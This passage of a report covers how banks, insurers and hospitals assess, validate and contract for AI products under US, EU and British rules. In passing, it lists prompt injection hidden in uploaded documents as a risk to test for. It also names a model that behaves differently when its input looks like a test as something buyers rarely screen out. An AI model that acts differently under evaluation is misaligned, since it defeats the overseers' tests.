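The mortgage bank first records the assistant in an inventory, with its owner, the data it can open and the actions it can take. It then assigns the assistant a risk tier. No US rule prescribes the tiers, but the OCC's framework suggests basing them on the possible consequences, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it. In one of its examples, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

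Unlike the federal government's security categories, these tiers can separate two assistants that read the same mortgage files. The bank would assign a higher tier to an assistant that recommends rejections than to one that sorts the files by date.

Closed models are difficult even to inventory. A bank may know that it bought a loan-processing product but not which model the product uses or whether the supplier recently switched models. It usually has to accept the supplier's written statement of the model's name and version, along with a promise to report changes.

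### Questionnaire and certificates

Next, the bank sends the vendor a questionnaire. DFS suggests asking about the vendor's access to systems and private data, its past security incidents and the strength of its cybersecurity program. DFS's guidance on AI also urges firms to assess vendors' own AI risks and demand prompt notice of security events, according to Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector* (2026). For the mortgage assistant, the bank should add questions about error rates on financial documents, tests for bias between groups of applicants, and resistance to instructions hidden in an uploaded payslip.

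Banks and AI suppliers may use the same word differently. A lab might call a model "validated" after running it on public benchmarks, while a bank means that an independent team has tested it for a particular use. A partnership that the US Treasury set up has published a lexicon of AI terms, which banks use in vendor due diligence, according to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*.

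Large vendors often send certificates instead of completing each bank's form. The most common is a SOC 2 Type II report on the vendor's controls. The report always covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity means that the system processes data completely and correctly according to its specification; it is not a test of the model's answers. The bank should check that the report covers the product it is buying, and read the list of controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate themselves.

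ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, deals with AI more directly. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and its effects on people, and keep improving how it manages them. An auditor checks that the company has a system for doing this and uses it. The certificate does not include error rates for the company's models, so a certified company with excellent processes could still sell a model that misreads payslips.

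Neither document is legally required in the US or the EU. EU rules under DORA let firms use such certificates and reports for critical functions but forbid them to rely on these alone over time. A European bank therefore needs to do more for these functions than collect a new SOC 2 report every year.

### Validation without the training data

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to the assistant, but the three parts of validation it describes are still useful. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that, under the OCC's framework, some model risk principles are instructive for generative AI too.

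| Part of validation | The bank's own default model | The closed mortgage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual soundness**: whether the design makes sense | Read the code, question the assumptions, examine the loans used to build it | Read the lab's published account of training and testing; compare several models on the same files |
| **Outcomes analysis**: whether the results are right | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Compare memos with the files and with experienced officers' work |
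| **Monitoring**: whether it keeps working | Track errors as the economy changes | Rerun a fixed set of files on a schedule and after every model change |

The largest loss is in the first row, because the bank can't find out whether the lab trained the model on biased lending decisions or on the benchmark whose results it advertises. An outside validator has the same problem, because the lab usually won't give it the training data either. Under SR 26-2, banks may already use substitutes, such as benchmarking against other models, when a model's theory is hard to examine, and they should understand the development data of models they buy.

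For the other two rows, the bank may be better placed than the lab to run the tests. It has thousands of closed mortgage files that have never been on the internet, and about 300 are enough for a first test meant to rule out an error rate above 1 percent. It can use the same files to test for bias. The validators should not report to the manager who wants to launch the product, and they should test the bank's instructions to the model as well as the model.

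US law entitles consumers who are denied a loan to the specific reasons for the decision. A language model can always give a plausible reason, but the bank can't confirm that this reason was what changed the output. It is safest for the loan officer to decide from the documents and write down the reasons, using the model's memo only to find the relevant pages.

### Contract and monitoring

A bank will try to get contractual commitments on whatever it couldn't inspect. It can't check the training data, so it asks the lab to confirm that the lab had the right to use the data and to cover copyright claims. It can't see whether its own files have been used for training, so it asks for a ban on that use, deletion deadlines and an auditor's report. To deal with updates, it asks for a fixed model version and notice before the lab retires that version. The law requires only some of these terms, and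 a small bank may have to accept the lab's standard agreement or buy through a larger supplier that has negotiated a better one.

Incident clauses are easier to negotiate because the bank has its own reporting deadlines. Under Part 500, it must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a reportable cybersecurity incident has occurred, including one at a vendor. Under DORA, it must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These deadlines would be of little use if a vendor took a week to tell its customers about an incident.

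Part 500, like FedRAMP's rules, usually doesn't require an inaccurate memo to be reported, so the bank needs a separate clause requiring the vendor to disclose accuracy problems it knows about.

After launch, the bank should sample live memos and count how often loan officers correct them. A falling correction rate could mean the assistant has improved or the officers have stopped checking, so the bank should occasionally insert a memo with a known mistake. It should also track how many of its other products depend on the same model. SR 26-2 recommends that banks consider such shared dependencies among conventional models, and the reasoning applies at least as well to a frontier model that may be used in a dozen products.

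### Whether buyers turn models away

There is very little public evidence that banks or insurers reject frontier models for lacking a safety feature. Banks rarely publish their AI contracts or announce failed purchases. Regulators' guidance sets out what firms should ask for, but doesn't show how often they reject suppliers that don't provide it.

The known cases mostly concern data and security. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in early 2023, reportedly as part of its normal controls on outside software. In April 2025 its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter urging software suppliers to put security ahead of new features, and disclosed that the bank had isolated some compromised suppliers. This shows that a large bank will cut off a supplier over a security failure, but not that it would do so because a model is too willing to help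 with cyberattacks or behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

Banks have weaker reasons to care about catastrophic misuse of a model than about data leaks. A bank loses money and customers if its mortgage files leak, but it loses almost nothing directly from a model's ability to help a stranger attack a power plant. Banks are therefore likely to push labs toward better data protection, more notice of changes and more reliable answers. They are much less likely to make labs test for catastrophic misuse, unless supervisors start asking banks about it. Supervisors' recent questions about autonomous systems are a small step in that direction.

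### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers also influence AI purchases by deciding which losses they will cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, and a narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

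American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That period starts before ChatGPT existed, so the first number must have been tiny. Insurers may worry more that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Suppose the mortgage bank pays its vendor $500,000 a year under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, a common limit. The assistant wrongly marks down applicants with self-employment income, and the bank settles with them for $4 million. The bank can recover at most $500,000 from the vendor. If its insurance excludes AI, it pays the remaining $3.5 million itself.

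A bank in this position has a strong reason to demand a higher limit or to keep the assistant away from lending decisions. But a blanket exclusion gives it no reason to choose a safer model, because the insurer won't cover losses from any model. Insurance that depends on the model's performance gives a better incentive. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The insurer has to measure a model's performance before selling such a policy, and it can charge less for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

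## What hospitals and health regulators require of AI suppliers

A hospital is responsible for the AI it buys, much as a bank is, but some health products also need a regulator's permission before they can be sold. The first test is whether the product is a medical device, which depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates them in Great Britain.

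Suppose a hospital wants an ambient scribe, an assistant that listens to a doctor talking with a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. A year later, the supplier adds a feature that suggests a diagnosis.

### The FDA's four conditions

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. The FDA revised its interpretation of this exclusion in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table applies the four legal conditions for the exclusion, as listed in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), to the assistant that suggests a diagnosis. The assistant must meet all four to be excluded.

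| Condition | Does the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment | Yes, if it works only from what people said. Probably not if it also listens to the patient's cough for signs of pneumonia |
| It displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Yes |
| It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations | Yes, if the suggestions go to the doctor. No, if they go to the patient |
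| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software | Depends on the design |

The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, and wants the software to show doctors what matters without too much detail. The assistant could quote the patient's description of chest pain next to the relevant passage of a guideline. The model may not have based its answer on that passage, but the doctor can still judge whether the diagnosis follows from the evidence.

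A doctor in a hurry can't independently review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA says software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition. An assistant that warned of strokes in an emergency room would therefore probably count as a medical device, even if it cited its sources well. The agency has not defined "time-critical".

The 2026 revision is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA used to expect a list of options, even where only one made sense. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. It did not explain how a maker should decide whether only one option is appropriate, and it could change its enforcement policy later, so a cautious supplier would still show the alternatives.

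The first version of the assistant, which only drafts notes, is probably not a medical device. According to Covington, the FDA has treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, though it is unclear how far this extends.

The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the guidance does not mention AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the agency did not seek public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. A company that sells a medical chatbot to doctors has to work out for itself how the four conditions apply.

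### Why the model itself is rarely cleared

An AI lab usually sells a general-purpose model for writing, coding and answering questions, so the FDA has no particular medical use to assess. If another company builds a product on that model to diagnose heart disease, that company has to show that the whole product works, including the model it didn't train. Any clearance covers that product, not the same model in the hospital's general chat tool.

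British law follows the same logic, and MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples. In one, a scribe is not a medical device because it only summarizes conversations. In another, an identical scribe is a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't change this if the maker makes medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations. Hospital buyers should therefore keep the supplier's sales presentations as well as its manual.

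The FDA is considering rules better suited to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use the technology, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA (2026)). The proposed framework rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The agency is also considering whether to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do (PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026)).

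Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for a defect in the model, but the hospital would still have to test the device with its own patients and doctors.

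### Changing the model in a cleared device

A maker that improves a cleared device may have to ask the FDA for permission again, which would be impractical for a product whose underlying model changes several times a year. A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and once the FDA has authorized the plan, it can make those changes without a new application for each (Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024)). The plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. A maker of the diagnostic assistant might fill them in like this:

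| Part of the plan | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Replace the language model with a newer version from the same lab |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Run both versions on 1,000 stored visits with confirmed diagnoses. The share of visits in which the assistant suggests the right diagnosis may fall by at most 1 percentage point overall and 2 points in any language group |
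| Assessment of their impact | The new version might suggest rare diseases more often and lead to unnecessary tests, so reviewers count those suggestions too |

If the new version improves from 91 to 93 percent overall but falls from 88 to 84 percent for Spanish-speaking patients, it fails, and the maker can't introduce it under the plan. FedRAMP, by contrast, lets a vendor add a model without testing its answers and tell customers up to ten business days later.

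The plan can't cover every change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA's latest guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission. Letting the assistant order drugs would almost certainly need one, because it would give the device a new use. It is less clear whether the FDA would accept a plan as broad as the one in the table, since a new frontier model can differ from the old one in ways nobody listed in advance.

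A device maker also depends on the lab's schedule for retiring models. If the lab retires the cleared version and its successor fails the test, the maker has no version it may sell. The maker should negotiate a long notice period before building a device on the lab's model.

### The privacy contract

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally requires a US hospital to have a business associate agreement with an AI supplier to which it sends identifiable patient records, whether or not the product is a medical device. The agreement limits what the supplier may do with the records and obliges it to protect them, report breaches, and return or destroy the records when the agreement ends, if feasible.

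The supplier must pass the same restrictions on to any subcontractor that handles the records. If the scribe company sends each conversation to a frontier lab, it needs an agreement with the lab too, and the hospital should ask for evidence of it. When a doctor pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account, there is usually no such agreement covering the data.

HIPAA gives the supplier up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the hospital, and many hospitals will want a shorter deadline. They should also state whether the supplier may de-identify the records and use them for training, because HIPAA no longer restricts data that has been properly de-identified.

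The agreement protects the records but does not ensure that the notes are accurate. The same is largely true of the SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates that hospitals, like banks, often collect from suppliers.

### The end of the federal model card

For nearly two years, since January 2025, certified electronic record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These have included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks. The list, known as a "model card", has set no minimum accuracy, but a hospital could use it to check, before using a tool on children, whether the developer had tested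 it only on adults.

ONC, the office that certifies record software, has repealed both duties. It proposed the repeal in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The final rule removed only 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed, but it still dropped the model card. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets most changes for 60 days after its publication on October 28 and the rest for January 1, 2027, so the repeal takes effect around the turn of the year.

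A hospital's purchasing committee could use the 31 facts about a sepsis alert, though ONC may be right that few doctors read them. Without a federal rule, a small hospital will find it harder to get these facts from a large supplier. Hospitals should save the existing cards now and ask for the same 31 facts in new contracts.

### Discrimination and accreditation

Hospitals that take federal money must not discriminate through the tools they use to make decisions about patients. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required them, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty falls on the hospital, which needs information from the supplier to meet it.

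The rule fits a risk score with ten listed inputs better than it fits a language model that reads a whole conversation. Nearly every medical note gives the patient's age and sex, so the diagnostic assistant arguably uses both on nearly every visit. In a paired test that changes only the patient's sex, some differences in the suggested diagnoses would be correct because some diseases are more common in one sex. Doctors would therefore have to review the results.

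The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, test tools on local data, keep monitoring them and report AI-related safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital wouldn't lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. Hospitals are still likely to include its recommendations in the questionnaires they send suppliers.

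### England's hazard logs

The NHS in England asks for a documented analysis of how the software could hurt a patient. No US rule requires this for a note-drafting assistant. The NHS standard DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or clinic that uses the software. Both apply to digital health products whether or not they are medical devices.

Under DCB0129, the supplier appoints a clinical safety officer and writes a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe. The log must track each hazard through detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The hospital writes its own log and safety case under DCB0160, because some hazards depend on local conditions. For instance, only the hospital knows that its doctors have ten minutes per patient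 and may approve notes without reading them.

A few entries for the note-drafting assistant might look like this. The hazards come from NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, and the details are invented.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Safeguard | Check after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note leaves out critical information, such as an allergy | A later doctor prescribes the drug | The doctor must confirm allergies before saving the note | Compare a sample of notes with recordings each month |
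| The assistant records a patient's "what if it's cancer?" as a diagnosis | Wrong treatment or needless alarm | Notes separate what the patient said from what the doctor concluded | Count how often doctors correct diagnoses |
| It misunderstands some accents or speech disorders | Missing symptoms | Test these groups before launch, and let doctors switch to typing | Compare correction rates between groups |

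NHS England tells hospitals to analyze their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also limits pilots to four months and bars suppliers from using them to avoid compliance. In a joint letter with the MHRA, it asks boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026).

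Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is a weaker duty than the mandatory compliance described in NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*. New laws allow future versions to bind both health bodies and their IT suppliers. In 11 focus groups for the review, participants supported mandatory standards but found that the existing ones lacked rules for AI. The consultation closed in September 2026.

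A national list of AI scribe suppliers helps hospitals collect the documents, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete and leaves each hospital to judge them.

### One assistant, two routes

The table shows what changes when the supplier adds the diagnostic feature.

| | Drafts visit notes | Also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **US status** | Probably administrative support | Exempt if it meets all four conditions, otherwise a device |
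| **US documents** | Privacy contract | The same, plus visible sources for each suggestion. A device normally also needs an FDA application, with evidence of performance and, if the maker wants one, a change control plan |
| **British status** | Not a device | A device, very likely in Class IIa |
| **Documents in England** | Both safety cases and hazard logs, and a data protection assessment | The same, plus certification by an approved body |
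| **Tests to run** | Omissions, inventions and errors by accent | Also whether the suggestions are right for each patient group, and whether doctors accept wrong ones |
| **After launch** | Audits of notes and local incident reports | The same. For a device, the maker must also monitor safety and report serious incidents to the regulator |

The same feature can need a certificate in Britain but no clearance in the United States. In Britain, a product that suggests diagnoses is a medical device even if a doctor reviews its suggestions. It falls into Class IIa, which requires outside certification, if it provides "decisive information" for a diagnosis or its maker claims that it helps clinicians diagnose.

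A supplier may present a new feature as a minor update even if it changes the product's legal status. In one of the MHRA's examples, an AI scribe offers optional "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, and this option makes the scribe a medical device despite the on-screen warnings. A hospital should have the supplier keep new features off by default until someone has checked whether they change the product's legal status.

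The Royal College of Physicians objects to the MHRA's decision to leave scribes unregulated. *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summary already involves judgments about what matters, and that the decision puts more responsibility on doctors and hospitals. The college is right about summaries, since a missing symptom can mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong suggestion. But the protection lost was modest. Until July 2026, suppliers on the national list had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest class, which needs no outside certification. The more serious loss is the maker's legal duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Hospitals can replace part of that duty with a contract term requiring the supplier to tell all its customers about dangerous errors.

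### How often hospitals test AI themselves

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (*Health Affairs*, January 2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. Of these hospitals, 65 percent used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that made their record software. Among the users, 61 percent reported using their own data to test models for accuracy, and 44 percent reported using it to test for bias.

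Hospitals were more likely to test AI tools if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. A poorer independent hospital that buys everything from one supplier is therefore the least likely to notice that a tool works badly for its patients, and losing the federal model card will hurt it most.

A federal analysis of the following year's survey found higher rates, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals may be testing more, but both surveys rely on self-reports, and a hospital could answer yes whether it had checked 20 records or 20,000. The surveys also asked about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of readmission, so they provide little evidence of how carefully hospitals test AI scribes.

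Scribes take more work to test than readmission scores. A hospital can check a readmission score against its records of thousands of past patients, but to test a scribe, someone has to listen to each recording and check the note. At ten minutes per visit and five per note, a 299-case test like the benefits agency's would take about 75 hours, plus another 75 for each accent tested separately. Few hospitals can do this for every group, but several that use the same scribe could share the work.
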